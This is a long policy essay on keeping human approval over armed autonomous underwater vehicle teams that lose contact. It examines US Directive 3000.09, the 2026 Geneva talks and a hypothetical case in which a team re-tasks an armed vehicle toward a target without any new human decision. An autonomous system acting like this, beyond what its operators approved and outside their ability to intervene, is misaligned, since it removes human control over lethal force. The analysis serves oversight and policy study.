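Better equipment would remove much of the delay. At 5,000 bits a second, the 20-kilobyte image takes 32 seconds to send, but the range at that speed is short, so a relay would have to travel with the team or a vehicle would have to go to the relay. A vehicle at the surface could send the image by radio in moments, but it would first have to leave the object. The assumption that the link can carry enough data is therefore reasonable for a team near a relay but false for the six-vehicle team in hour 9.

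#### Whether the human really judges

An operator who receives only "class A, 80 per cent" can either accept the figure or distrust the software in general. This is very close to the button-pressing that Roff and Moyes refuse to call control. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want a weapon to give its operator understandable information about how it processed the data and why it proposes an action. Under water, those reasons must fit into the same 30 bytes as the image.

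The answers available to the operator also matter. In CODE, a US military research programme for drones, the vehicles recommend actions, and a human can approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. The third option makes it easier for the operator to admit doubt. On the Utah link, however, it could take another 44 minutes, which gives a tired operator a reason to approve or reject instead.

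A navy could use exercises to test whether its operators really judge each request, by including some that they should refuse. An operator who approves every request adds delay but little control. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that even a conscientious operator judges a case that others have prepared, because analysts and planners chose the classes and the area beforehand. The operator's final judgement still has value, but approving each act depends on decisions already made in the plan.

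When a team is out of contact, act approval effectively bans any act that needs approval. Critics could see this as the rule's greatest drawback, because the team may lose an object that a human would have let it follow. People who want a human to judge every use of force would see the ban as the rule's purpose.

### Which teams can honour which approval

The forms of approval differ in what they demand after launch, and some team structures can meet those demands more easily than others.

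| Form of approval | What it needs from the link after launch | What it leaves to the machines | Which teams can honour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Nothing, unless the human wants to withdraw or renew it | Which vehicle does what, to which object and when, within the limits | All three, if every vehicle carries the limits itself |
| Target class | Nothing for the permission, but teammates must share labels | Recognising the class | All three, though the vehicle that acts may rely on another vehicle's label |
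| Area and time | Nothing, apart from position corrections | Everything inside the area until the time runs out | All three, since each vehicle can check its own position and clock |
| Task type | Nothing, if the vehicles share definitions | Deciding which type an action belongs to | Leader-follower and hierarchical teams if orders name the type; peer-to-peer teams if the allocation rule bars types by vehicle |
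| Duty to surface and ask | A short exchange at the surface or a relay | Recognising when to ask | All three, but a peer-to-peer team needs a rule for who asks |
| Act | A working link at that moment, with enough capacity for evidence | Carrying out the action | Leader-follower teams most easily; hierarchical teams if orders pass down unchanged; peer-to-peer teams if they freeze the assignment |

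The row on task types doesn't hold for a follower that only copies its leader's movement, since it goes wherever the leader goes. A limit on where the follower may go works better, because the follower can check it without knowing why the leader is moving.

Act approval suits a peer-to-peer team poorly because the task can pass to another vehicle before the operator's answer arrives. Suppose vehicle 3 asks for permission to inspect an object again, and vehicle 1 then wins the task with a higher bid. The operator approved only vehicle 3. If vehicle 1 uses that approval, the team is treating it as the looser kind, which doesn't specify a vehicle. The team could freeze the assignment until the answer arrives, but a vehicle that missed the message about the freeze might still take the task. In a team with a leader, the leader can hold the task until the answer arrives.

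Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found a similar trade-off when they ranked four ways of controlling swarms. Centralised control makes the group more predictable for the human but dependent on one robot. When the robots decide among themselves how to carry out a command, the group withstands losses better, but its actions are harder to predict. The ranking assumes otherwise equal conditions. No armed force had a swarm in operation that they could study, so they relied on existing literature, 21 interviews and a discussion among 15 experts, and the ranking is best read as informed opinion. They mention underwater systems as a case where communication may not be possible at all, which would rule out a human approving each act under any of the four.

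Even in a team with a leader, the coordinator may ask for approval and then fail, so that the operator's yes reaches a successor that has no record of the request. The answer should therefore repeat the vehicle number, action code, object number, position and expiry time from the request. These five fields would take about 14 bytes, which leaves room in a 30-byte message for a short code to prove who sent it.

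## What official rules require when contact is lost

Official rules on autonomous weapons rarely single out underwater vehicles. One of the most detailed, US Directive 3000.09, applies to armed systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space. It binds the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, but not other countries' navies. The department's current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012.

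### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, guide the weapon and decide when to fire, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

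The term "specific target group" covers a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a class of target or a model of tank. In the six-vehicle mission, the operator approved engagements against a class, so the armed vehicle was autonomous in the directive's sense from hour 0, and losing contact in hour 3 didn't change that. If the operator had chosen one particular object before launch, the vehicle would have been semi-autonomous, and it would have remained so after losing contact as long as it engaged only that object.

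### A sentence that disappeared in 2023

The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had an explicit rule on lost contact for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised human had not already selected. The weapon could still engage a target that a person had chosen before the link was lost.

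The 2023 version does not contain this sentence. Other clauses preserve part of its effect:

| Situation | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft loses contact | Its design must stop it from engaging targets that no human selected | No separate rule, but a weapon intended to choose its own targets at that point counts as autonomous |
| A weapon cannot complete an engagement as the operator intended | It must stop or "seek" more human input; the limit is time | It must stop or "obtain" more operator input; the limits are time, area and other constraints |
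| An operator-supervised weapon defends against a sudden attack | No senior review for defending crewed craft and installations | No senior review for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels either |

A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails goes through much the same procedure under the 2012 and 2023 versions of the rules. The 2023 version exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. This weapon has such a mode, so three senior officials must approve it. The 2012 version also let designers ask senior officials to approve a weapon that broke the lost-contact rule.

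The versions differ more when the behaviour is accidental. Suppose a fault makes a vehicle treat the last label it received as the operator's choice whenever messages stop. The 2012 sentence required a design that prevents this. The 2023 version treats it as a failure, lists "communications degradation" among the possible causes, and requires designers only to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". According to the definition, that does not mean the lowest possible risk.

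The 2023 version is stricter in one respect. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, it must stop or "obtain" more input, where the older text used "seek". Under the new wording, a vehicle that surfaces, asks for input and gets no reply must stop, because it has not obtained any. This clause also applies to autonomous weapons, but only to engagements, so it does not cover a vehicle that is only searching, even if it follows an object all day.

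A navy might argue that its armed underwater vehicle is exempt from senior review because it is there to defend the uncrewed search vehicles. However, the exemption requires the weapon to be "operator-supervised", meaning designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. After hour 3 nobody could do that. The navy's lawyers could reply that the definition concerns the design, and that the vehicle was designed for supervision even if the link is down. Under that reading, the supervision requirement would have almost no effect underwater, where designers know that the link will often fail.

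### Why nobody has to approve each shot

The department requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement sets no fixed level and applies to the use of force in general. Before development starts, reviewers check that the design allows this judgement in the weapon's intended "planning and employment processes". A commander who studies a plan in port can therefore satisfy the requirement, at least on paper.

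The rest of the directive supports this reading, because it includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. If a person had to approve every engagement, such weapons would be unlawful and the department would not need the procedure. If senior officials agree, the directive permits level 5 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's five-level scale, a level the two authors never accept.

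Those officials approve a type of weapon, which is neither plan approval nor act approval. Before formal development, the request goes to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters operational use, it goes to the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. An engagement in hour 9 could then rest on a vehicle design approved years earlier and a plan approved that morning, with no human decision about the object itself.

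The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A separate part of the directive requires a legal review, so the waiver should not remove that requirement.

The directive sets only minimum requirements. Anyone who authorises or operates these weapons must also follow the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force. A commander who wants a human to judge each target can use those rules to require act approval for a particular mission. An armed vehicle out of contact would then have to hold its fire, whatever senior officials had approved.

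### One armed vehicle, five unarmed ones

The directive covers weapon systems. It excludes unarmed platforms and, since 2023, has expressly excluded autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Five of the team's six vehicles carry no weapon, but a searcher finds and labels the object, and the coordinator or an allocation rule may then send the armed vehicle there.

The directive relies on the US military's dictionary to define "weapon system" as one or more weapons together with all the equipment, personnel and means of delivery they require for self-sufficiency. Whether the searchers are part of the weapon system then depends on what the armed vehicle can do alone. If it has no sensor that can recognise the approved class of target, it needs the searchers' labels, and the searchers seem to be part of the system. If it can find and recognise targets by itself, the searchers are useful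 but not required, and a lawyer could argue that they are outside the system.

The department's definition of target selection points toward the wider reading. In 2012, the department defined selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, but in 2023 it changed this to the "identification" of a target for engagement. If a searcher's label causes the armed vehicle to engage, the unarmed searcher has arguably selected the target.

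What a review should cover also depends on the team's structure. In a leader-follower team, the coordinator's software orders the armed vehicle to move, so reviewers could hardly leave it out. In a peer-to-peer team, every vehicle's bids help determine where the armed vehicle goes, which suggests including all six. If a follower only keeps station on another vehicle, that vehicle determines its movements but perhaps not its targets.

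Under the narrow reading, a software update to the searchers would not count as a change to the weapon. In the earlier example, 198 of the 200 objects the team comes across are outside the approved class. An update that raised the rate of false labels from 5 to 10 per cent would raise the expected number of false targets from about 10 to about 20, without any change to the armed vehicle. The directive offers some protection, because officials must verify before a weapon enters use that someone is monitoring changes in its "data inputs", which would include the searchers' labels.

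Under the wide reading, testing becomes much harder. After a software change, testers have to identify any new operating state and characterise how the system behaves in it. Changes to the table of possible transitions between states may require testing the whole system again. If the armed vehicle has five states, such as searching, inspecting, following, surfacing and returning, that table has 25 entries. Six vehicles with five states each have 15,625 combined states, so their table has about 244 million entries. Most of those transitions would be impossible or equivalent to others, but someone would have to show which ones.

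The exclusion of mines also makes some weapons hard to classify. The US Navy classed its former CAPTOR weapon, a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water, as a mine. An armed vehicle that waits on the seabed looks somewhat similar, but a vehicle that travels, searches and takes tasks from a team does not, and calling it a mine to avoid the directive would be hard to defend.

### When a new mission needs a new review

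A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments or targets, or the countermeasures the department expects from an adversary, have changed so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Senior officials must then approve it again, both before formal development and before use.

A navy might get approval for its team to search open water and engage one class of target. Adding a second class of target before a later mission would change the intended target set, and sending the same team into a busy strait would change the environment. Replacing one searcher with an identical one would presumably need no review. The word "substantially" leaves many cases between these unclear, and a working group of officials can advise on them when a military department asks.

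These rules cover changes people make to a weapon. No clause deals with a team that changes its own mission at sea, and no senior official could review the change in hour 9 anyway, so the duties fall on people before launch. Regional commanders must use each weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing and approval, and must make sure nobody employs it outside the approved uses. If an allocation rule can assign the armed vehicle a task the reviewers never considered, the commander risks breaking this duty by launching the team.

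A careful navy would write the allocation rule to ban tasks outside the approved mission set, rather than only penalize them, and have each vehicle enforce the ban. But a ban only works for tasks that somebody has defined. The reviewers might have approved "search" and "engage" without discussing whether the armed vehicle may wait near an object, and the directive lets semi-autonomous weapons track and identify possible targets without human approval.

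### Washington's changes in 2026

The US rules are under revision. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian newspaper report based on the Washington Post. In mid-August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023. The deadline passed by 28 September at the latest, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of that month, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

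Before the deadline, Noah Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. For underwater teams, a useful update would specify whether unarmed vehicles that supply target information are part of the weapon system. Restoring the 2012 sentence on lost communications would also help, but it would not restrict weapons that officials have approved as autonomous.

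The department's joint targeting doctrine, which tells commanders how to choose and engage targets, was updated in April 2026 and reportedly describes future AI that starts actions while humans monitor it. Like a human veto, this monitoring ends when contact is lost. In June, Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian report that relays Bloomberg, described a larger future role for AI in choosing targets. The doctrine does not replace the directive, so an autonomous weapon would still need the directive's senior review.

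### The Geneva elements

International talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. In 2023 the members told a group of governmental experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. That mandate left the instrument's legal nature open, the group's chair reported in a UN transcript. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text is not binding, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* noted, but it could lead to a treaty.

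It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and a set of technological components "operating together". Together, these must be able to identify, select and engage a target with deadly results without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), doubts the chair's assurance that the new wording means the same. For example, a missile battery may receive data from a weather station but be able to fire without it. The earlier wording would exclude the station, while "operating together" might include it.

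This wording fits an underwater team better than the Pentagon's. If a search vehicle identifies an object, an auction sends the armed vehicle and the armed vehicle engages, the combination has done all three. The unarmed vehicles would probably count as part of the weapon system, even if the armed one could engage the target without them. But Sari points out that in a network, the component that finds, confirms or engages a target may change with circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon system. In a peer-to-peer team, the combination could change with every round of bids.

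Sari also notes that because the text applies according to what equipment can do, equipment might count merely because it could feed information to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review its legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty provision on new weapons that the British organisation is named after. A survey vehicle that can send labels to an armed vehicle in its team could need such a review, even if it usually maps the seabed.

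In another respect the Geneva text is narrower than the US directive, which also covers non-lethal force. An armed vehicle that could only destroy uncrewed equipment might fall under the directive but not the Geneva text, because nobody would die. One that can attack a crewed submarine would fall under both.

#### Human judgement and control

Drafts of the elements used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved the phrase from the part that restates existing law to the part with obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggested a new duty, which some governments did not want.

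The adopted report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It does not specify when the human must act. An earlier version also required a person to review AI-identified targets, but the United States and Russia forced the removal of that requirement, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post.

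This was probably the most important deletion for underwater teams. Read strictly, a duty to review each target before an attack is a form of act approval, so it would have barred a team out of contact from engaging anything that its own software had found. Without that duty, a state can argue that a human exercised judgement by approving the target class, area and time before launch. Governments that consider this too little can still invoke the general requirement of control, but they have to argue about its meaning case by case.

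According to Adevărul, the two countries pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day. The UN had switched off its cameras, civil society representatives had to leave, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Human Rights Watch reports that references to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also lost, and that the scope shrank from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

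Losing traceability matters for a team that makes decisions using six tables of bids, because investigators depend on those records. The Pentagon's own directive still requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. American negotiators thus resisted some requirements in an international text that the Pentagon already imposes, which is consistent with Washington's preference for national rules.

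#### Area, duration and accountability

Limits on area and time predate the 2026 text. The expert group concluded in its 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a system can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. A team can keep to these limits without contact, apart from navigation errors. The US requirement to complete engagements within an intended time and area is similar, but it doesn't cover the hours of searching and tracking beforehand, as a limit on the whole operation does.

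The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have allowed states to use lethal autonomous weapons only in accordance with humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish between military and civilian targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. It would also have barred states from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply, except for the smallest number needed for training and countermeasures. The adopted version still restricts weapons that cannot comply, but it drops references to design and development, which may weaken any duty to address the problem before a weapon exists.

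Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) reports that a draft from March 2026 stated that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control". That chain is easy to identify when the operator launches the team, but it is harder to say who in it should be held responsible for an assignment that the vehicles made in hour 9.

### What governments agreed in November

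By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were members of the Convention. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 members, but the Convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start negotiations.

At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, members agreed to give an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The decision creates no new duty for a navy that launches an armed team in the meantime.

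The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States had also sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Türkiye is more precise about contact. After the September report, its delegate told the meeting, according to a UN transcript, that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. On this view, a team may operate out of contact, and human approval of its plan can be enough if existing law allows the attack. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become a step toward a binding treaty. None of the three governments blocked the November decision, perhaps because it leaves the question of a treaty open.

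The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, said that the conference had missed an opportunity, noting that in October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. Anews reported that the ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest.

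Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed that these restrictions include limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration, and human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. A navy could program the limits into an underwater team's software, but nobody can intervene in time when the team is out of contact. Under this rule, an armed vehicle that lost its link would have to switch off its weapon until contact resumed or return to where someone could reach it. A navy could test both behaviors before launch.

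## When a team out of contact re-tasks itself toward an engagement

A team can get most of the way to an engagement without using a weapon or breaking any limit its operator set. The plan in the six-vehicle mission does not cover the steps between searching and engaging, so the team's software fills them in.

### From searching to using the weapon

| Step | What it adds | Who wants a new human decision here |
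|---|---|---|
| 1. Search an area | Information about the area, but nothing yet about a particular object | Nobody, if the plan covers the area |
| 2. Classify an object | A label, on which every later step relies | The governments that wanted the Geneva text to require a person to review targets that AI identifies |
| 3. Track the object | The team can find the object again | Hardly anyone; the US directive lets semi-autonomous weapons track without approval |
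| 4. Move an armed vehicle closer | An engagement becomes possible within minutes, and others may notice the vehicle | No official rule, unless the move breaks a limit on area |
| 5. Assign the armed vehicle the target | One particular object is now the thing to attack | Amoroso and Tamburrini, as their default; the US directive, only for semi-autonomous weapons |
| 6. Use the weapon | Damage that nobody can undo | Roff and Moyes, for every attack |

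Most rules and proposals focus on steps 5 and 6. By then the team has already determined which object matters, which armed vehicle is near it and how much time a person would have to think.

The delay depends heavily on when the team asks for permission. Suppose that in hour 9 the armed vehicle is patrolling just north of the line, 3 kilometres from the object. At 1.5 metres a second it needs 33 minutes to get there, while a searcher needs about 40 minutes to surface, get an answer and return. If the armed vehicle waits for the answer before setting off, it arrives 73 minutes after the searcher left. If it sets off when the searcher does, it arrives 7 minutes before the answer. If nobody asks until the weapon is ready, the armed vehicle has to stay near the object for another 40 minutes, during which an object drifting at 1 metre a second travels 2.4 kilometres. Asking early therefore wastes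 the least time, but the operator still has to choose between an armed vehicle that approaches without permission and one that starts 40 minutes late.

The team could have asked for approval, since a searcher can surface. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) distinguishes whether underwater communication is possible from whether it is desirable. Silence hides the vehicles and gives an adversary fewer chances to jam them or take them over. It also prevents operators from sending new orders or checking the vehicles' status, so the ability to operate without communication is both the most useful feature of these systems to a navy and the most worrying. In hour 9 the team is out of contact partly because its plan lets it stay submerged.

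### Hour 9 under each structure

The searcher's software estimates a 60 per cent chance that the object belongs to the approved class. In all three versions, the designers have programmed the team to send whichever vehicle is best placed to follow up likely targets.

In a leader-follower team, the searcher reports in its polling slot, and the coordinator then orders the searcher to keep tracking and the armed vehicle to wait in a cell near the object. The armed vehicle receives only the order, without a reason or a confidence score. The operator's plan limits only where the armed vehicle may engage, so plan approval does not stop this move. It could do so if the coordinator's list of allowed tasks excluded the move, or if the armed vehicle refused any cell south of the line. Under act approval, the coordinator would hold back the order until a person answered.

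In a hierarchical team, two vehicles change the tasks. The section leader receives the report and sends a second searcher to track the object. It then tells the coordinator that an object of the approved class is in that cell and that the section is tracking it. The 60 per cent figure is lost because the summary has no field for it. The coordinator's software sends the armed vehicle south, as it would for any tracked object of that class. Neither step looks like a decision to prepare an attack. The rule that no level may grant more than it holds would stop the section leader from calling the armed vehicle, but it doesn't restrain the coordinator, which commands that vehicle. An act approval would work at the coordinator, but the tracking would still go ahead unless the plan listed it among the actions that need an answer.

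In a peer-to-peer team, the searcher adds a second look at the object to the task list, and the rule reserves second looks for another vehicle. Under the scoring from the earlier auction, the armed vehicle bids 40 points from 3 kilometres away and the nearest free searcher bids 20 from 4 kilometres, so the armed vehicle wins the task and goes. The vehicles exchange only tables of bids, and none of these contains an order to move a weapon closer. Step 2, a better classification, has caused step 4 as a side effect. A plan approval can prevent this if it includes the earlier ban on second looks by the armed vehicle. For an act approval, the team would have to freeze the auction result while a vehicle surfaces to ask.

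Suppose the armed vehicle has arrived, and the object, 1 kilometre south of the line, starts drifting north at 1 metre a second. After about 17 minutes it crosses the line. It has the approved label, it is in the approved area, and the 24 hours have not run out, so the approval from hour 0 now covers an engagement. The armed vehicle is right beside the object. If it had stayed on patrol, the object would have crossed almost 3 kilometres away from it, perhaps beyond the reach of its sensors. No person has decided anything since hour 0. The re-tasking in hour 9 broke no limit on the weapon, but it created the opportunity to use it.

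### Does approving the goal approve the means?

A navy could argue that a team that re-tasks itself inside an approved plan needs no new approval. The operator approved a goal, which was to find targets of one class and engage them in the north. On this view, approving a goal also approves the means of reaching it, and re-tasking changes only the means.

Approval of a plan has to cover some changes of task, because nobody can write down every move in advance. If each change needed its own consent, plan approval would become approval of each act.

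The second premise is too broad, because people approve goals with some range of means in mind. A homeowner who asks a builder for a warmer house has approved insulation, and probably new windows, but not a pipe through the neighbour's garden. A more careful premise is that the operator approves only means that fit the plan's limits and that a reasonable operator would have expected. This is plausible, but the conclusion then depends on what someone in port could expect. In the earlier auction, moving the object 300 metres was enough to produce an assignment the operator probably would not have foreseen.

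The premise that re-tasking changes only the means can also be false. In the south, the operator approved only searching. An armed vehicle that goes south to be near a possible target serves the goal of engaging, which the operator approved only for the north. A defender of the re-tasking might answer that the vehicle went south for a second look, which is part of searching. That is true in the peer-to-peer team, but the name of a task reveals little about its effects.

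How well the argument holds depends on what the team changes. Suppose one searcher runs low on battery and another takes over as tracker. If the operator approved tracking at all, the argument holds, because the action, the limits and the type of vehicle stay the same. But the new tracker's position estimate could be off by 200 metres, so it might pick up the wrong object and apply the old label to something nobody has classified. Having the two searchers track the object together for a few minutes would reduce that risk. The time limit must also carry over from one vehicle to the next. If a two-hour permission to track restarted with each vehicle, four searchers could follow an object for eight hours.

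An armed vehicle that only moves closer is a harder case. In the north, permission to engage reasonably includes permission to approach. In the south, the move needs its own approval, even though a defender could say that it harms nobody and that the vehicle can always turn back. *Military autonomous underwater vehicles* (Tärnholm and Liwång, 2022) counts the mere presence of an armed vehicle as a risk to its surroundings, because the vehicle can make decisions about using its weapon. UNIDIR also warns that states may find autonomous systems more threatening than crewed vessels, because a navy that risks no crew may behave more aggressively. A submarine crew that hears an unknown vehicle approaching cannot know about a line on the operator's map and might fire first, a risk the operator never accepted.

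Now suppose the team has two armed vehicles. The operator approves an engagement by the first, which then falls silent, and the second takes over its approval. Even if the two are identical and the operator cared only about the result, this differs from one searcher replacing another, because the silent vehicle may still be working. Two vehicles would then hold an approval that the operator gave to one. If the first vehicle failed because its recognition software crashed on this object, the second could fail the same way, since it runs the same software. The operator may also have picked the first vehicle for a reason that the approval doesn't mention, such as its distance from a shipping lane. A human must therefore decide whether to allow the transfer, but the operator can do this in port by naming a substitute and the conditions for using it.

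The argument fails completely when the team splits in two, each half has an armed vehicle, and both act on the operator's approval of a single engagement. The second attack is not a means to anything the operator approved. The operator also had to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of one attack, and a second may bring much less advantage, for example if sinking one ship already blocks a channel.

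### The submarine captain

UNIDIR notes that poor communication is one of the oldest problems in naval warfare and historically required giving commanders a high degree of autonomy. A submarine captain who has orders to use force but cannot reach headquarters works out the purpose of those orders and may turn the boat toward an engagement without asking anyone. If that is acceptable, someone defending a vehicle team that does the same can ask why software acting on an approved plan is different.

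The captain knows the purpose of the orders and can notice when following them would no longer serve it. Suppose the orders are to sink ships that supply a garrison, and the captain sees the same ships evacuating the garrison under a white flag. Sinking them would no longer serve the purpose, although their class, the area and the dates still match the orders. An underwater vehicle checks only the class, the area and the time, unless its designers added a rule about white flags.

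Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, list judgements of this kind that arise at sea. To avoid attacking a neutral warship, a weapon may have to infer the ship's nationality from its past movements and judge whether it poses a threat, since tonnage and armament may not be enough. It also has to recognise a surrender made with lights, flags or a change in behaviour, and notice when a ship is too badly damaged to fight, even if the crew cannot signal. People can sometimes make these judgements because they know a lot about the world and about why others act as they do. Sparrow and Lucas also argue that the sea is in some ways the easiest place for machines to tell targets apart, especially when hunting submarines, because few civilian submarines resemble military ones. That helps with classifying the object in hour 9, but much less with deciding whether anyone should still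 attack it.

A captain also works with people who can object. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow. An officer on board later said that the captain wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo and that Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Historians dispute the details. The story is some evidence for the value of a second person, but also against relying on captains.

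Human captains can also act on outdated information. On 4 May 1945 the German navy ordered its submarines to stop attacking. The next day U-853 sank an American coal ship off Rhode Island, and nobody knows whether its captain had received the order. Tärnholm and Liwång relay the argument that machines might fight more humanely because they feel no fear or stress. Lucas thinks machines may come to weigh harm against military advantage better than people, but Sparrow thinks they will be unable to do this for the foreseeable future.

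Even if Lucas is right, the comparison doesn't justify what the team did in hour 9. Navies give captains discretion because captains can judge whether an action still serves its purpose. A vehicle that only checks three conditions has the same freedom but can't make that judgement. The comparison is therefore a poor defence of steps 5 and 6, though it is a fair defence of plan approval for choosing which searcher should track an object, where that judgement hardly matters.

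The boat also has only one captain. If the captain dies, the next officer takes over the orders and can reconsider whether to carry them out. The boat cannot split into two halves that both follow the same order.

### How long one decision can last

Sparrow and Lucas think much depends on whether people treat an armed underwater vehicle as a weapon or as a vessel. If an enemy ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, the sinking is a tragedy but not a crime, whereas firing on a ship that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. If the underwater vehicle is treated as a weapon, it resembles the torpedo, and whether the attack is a crime depends on what the officer knew at launch. If it is treated as a vessel, it must be able to recognise the surrender itself. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that the torpedo comparison holds if days rather than hours pass between launch and attack.

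They also observe that the more roles a system can fill, the more natural it is to see it as a vessel. Re-tasking adds to that impression, since a torpedo does not take over another torpedo's job. A navy that gives its team more freedom to re-task itself therefore weakens its argument that only the launch should be judged.

Tärnholm and Liwång, of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the Swedish Defence University, study these questions through two hypothetical missions with a much longer delay, each lasting three weeks without human contact. Southland, a country in conflict with Northland, sends a single small underwater vehicle through an archipelago with narrow straits, fishing boats, a neutral neighbour and a demilitarised zone. In one mission, the vehicle is unarmed and records which ships enter and leave a Northland harbour, then brings the information home. In the other,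 it is armed, waits at the edge of Northland's territorial waters, and uses force against designated ships.

If a navigation error sends a vehicle to the wrong harbour, an unarmed vehicle will collect useless information, but an armed one may attack the wrong ship. Tärnholm and Liwång point out that the crew of a crewed platform evaluates the consequences just before launching a torpedo, whereas an armed vehicle may use force weeks after it is launched, and nobody may be able to abort the attack.

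If the hourly chance of a relevant change is 2 per cent, as assumed earlier, at least one such change in three weeks is almost certain. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance is about 64 per cent. The change could be as large as the end of the war or as small as a change in a ship's acoustic signature, the sound pattern software uses to recognise the ship. UNIDIR notes that signatures change as parts wear out or a shipyard refits the ship. A vehicle in the water can't receive the updated catalogue.

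Tärnholm and Liwång, who do not oppose armed vehicles, argue that navies reject systems with large expected benefits because people compare the worst thing a new system might do with the ordinary risks of a human-controlled one. They recommend operating unarmed vehicles first to learn how reliable they are, which is sensible for navigation and recognition. Officers would learn more about engagements if the vehicles also recorded every moment at which their software would have used a weapon, so that the officers could judge those moments afterwards. Tärnholm and Liwång's missions involve one vehicle each, so they do not test what happens when approvals move between vehicles.

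### Safeguards and what they cost

Sparrow and Lucas expect navies to be eager for armed autonomous submersibles. They describe large arrays of networked sensors that pass target information to a few armed vehicles waiting nearby, which is a larger version of the six-vehicle team. They suspect that the debate over such systems will end as the debate over crewed submarines did, with states permitting them. If so, the safeguards that survive will be those whose military disadvantages navies can accept.

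The best-established idea is to make approval expire. UNIDIR cites a 1907 treaty under which free-floating contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. For an underwater team, the equivalent moment is the loss of contact. The treaty sets no such limit for anchored mines, which suggests that its drafters worried most about weapons that move. Sparrow and Lucas similarly want autonomous weapons to become harmless on instruction or after a set period. An instruction may never reach a submerged team, so the team has to rely on the set period.

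If permission lasted an hour, an armed vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres a second could engage only within 5.4 kilometres of where it last had contact. In the six-vehicle mission, the permission would end in hour 4, five hours before the team found the object. A six-hour limit would require three renewals, which would take one vehicle away from its work for two hours in total. Operators could set a different limit for each step, for example 24 hours for searching, six for tracking and one for using the weapon.

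If an approval cannot pass to another vehicle, a second vehicle cannot use one that a silent first vehicle may already have used. But if the first vehicle is lost, its approval is lost too. A navy can partly make up for this by transferring the approval at a set time, which requires no message. For example, the operator could approve one engagement by the first armed vehicle until hour 12, or by the second from hour 13 if the first has not used the approval. However, the second vehicle cannot know what a silent teammate did, so the operator must either accept the risk of two engagements or give the second vehicle no approval.

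Naming one vehicle also stops a split team from using the approval twice, but the half without that vehicle may find the better target and have to leave it.

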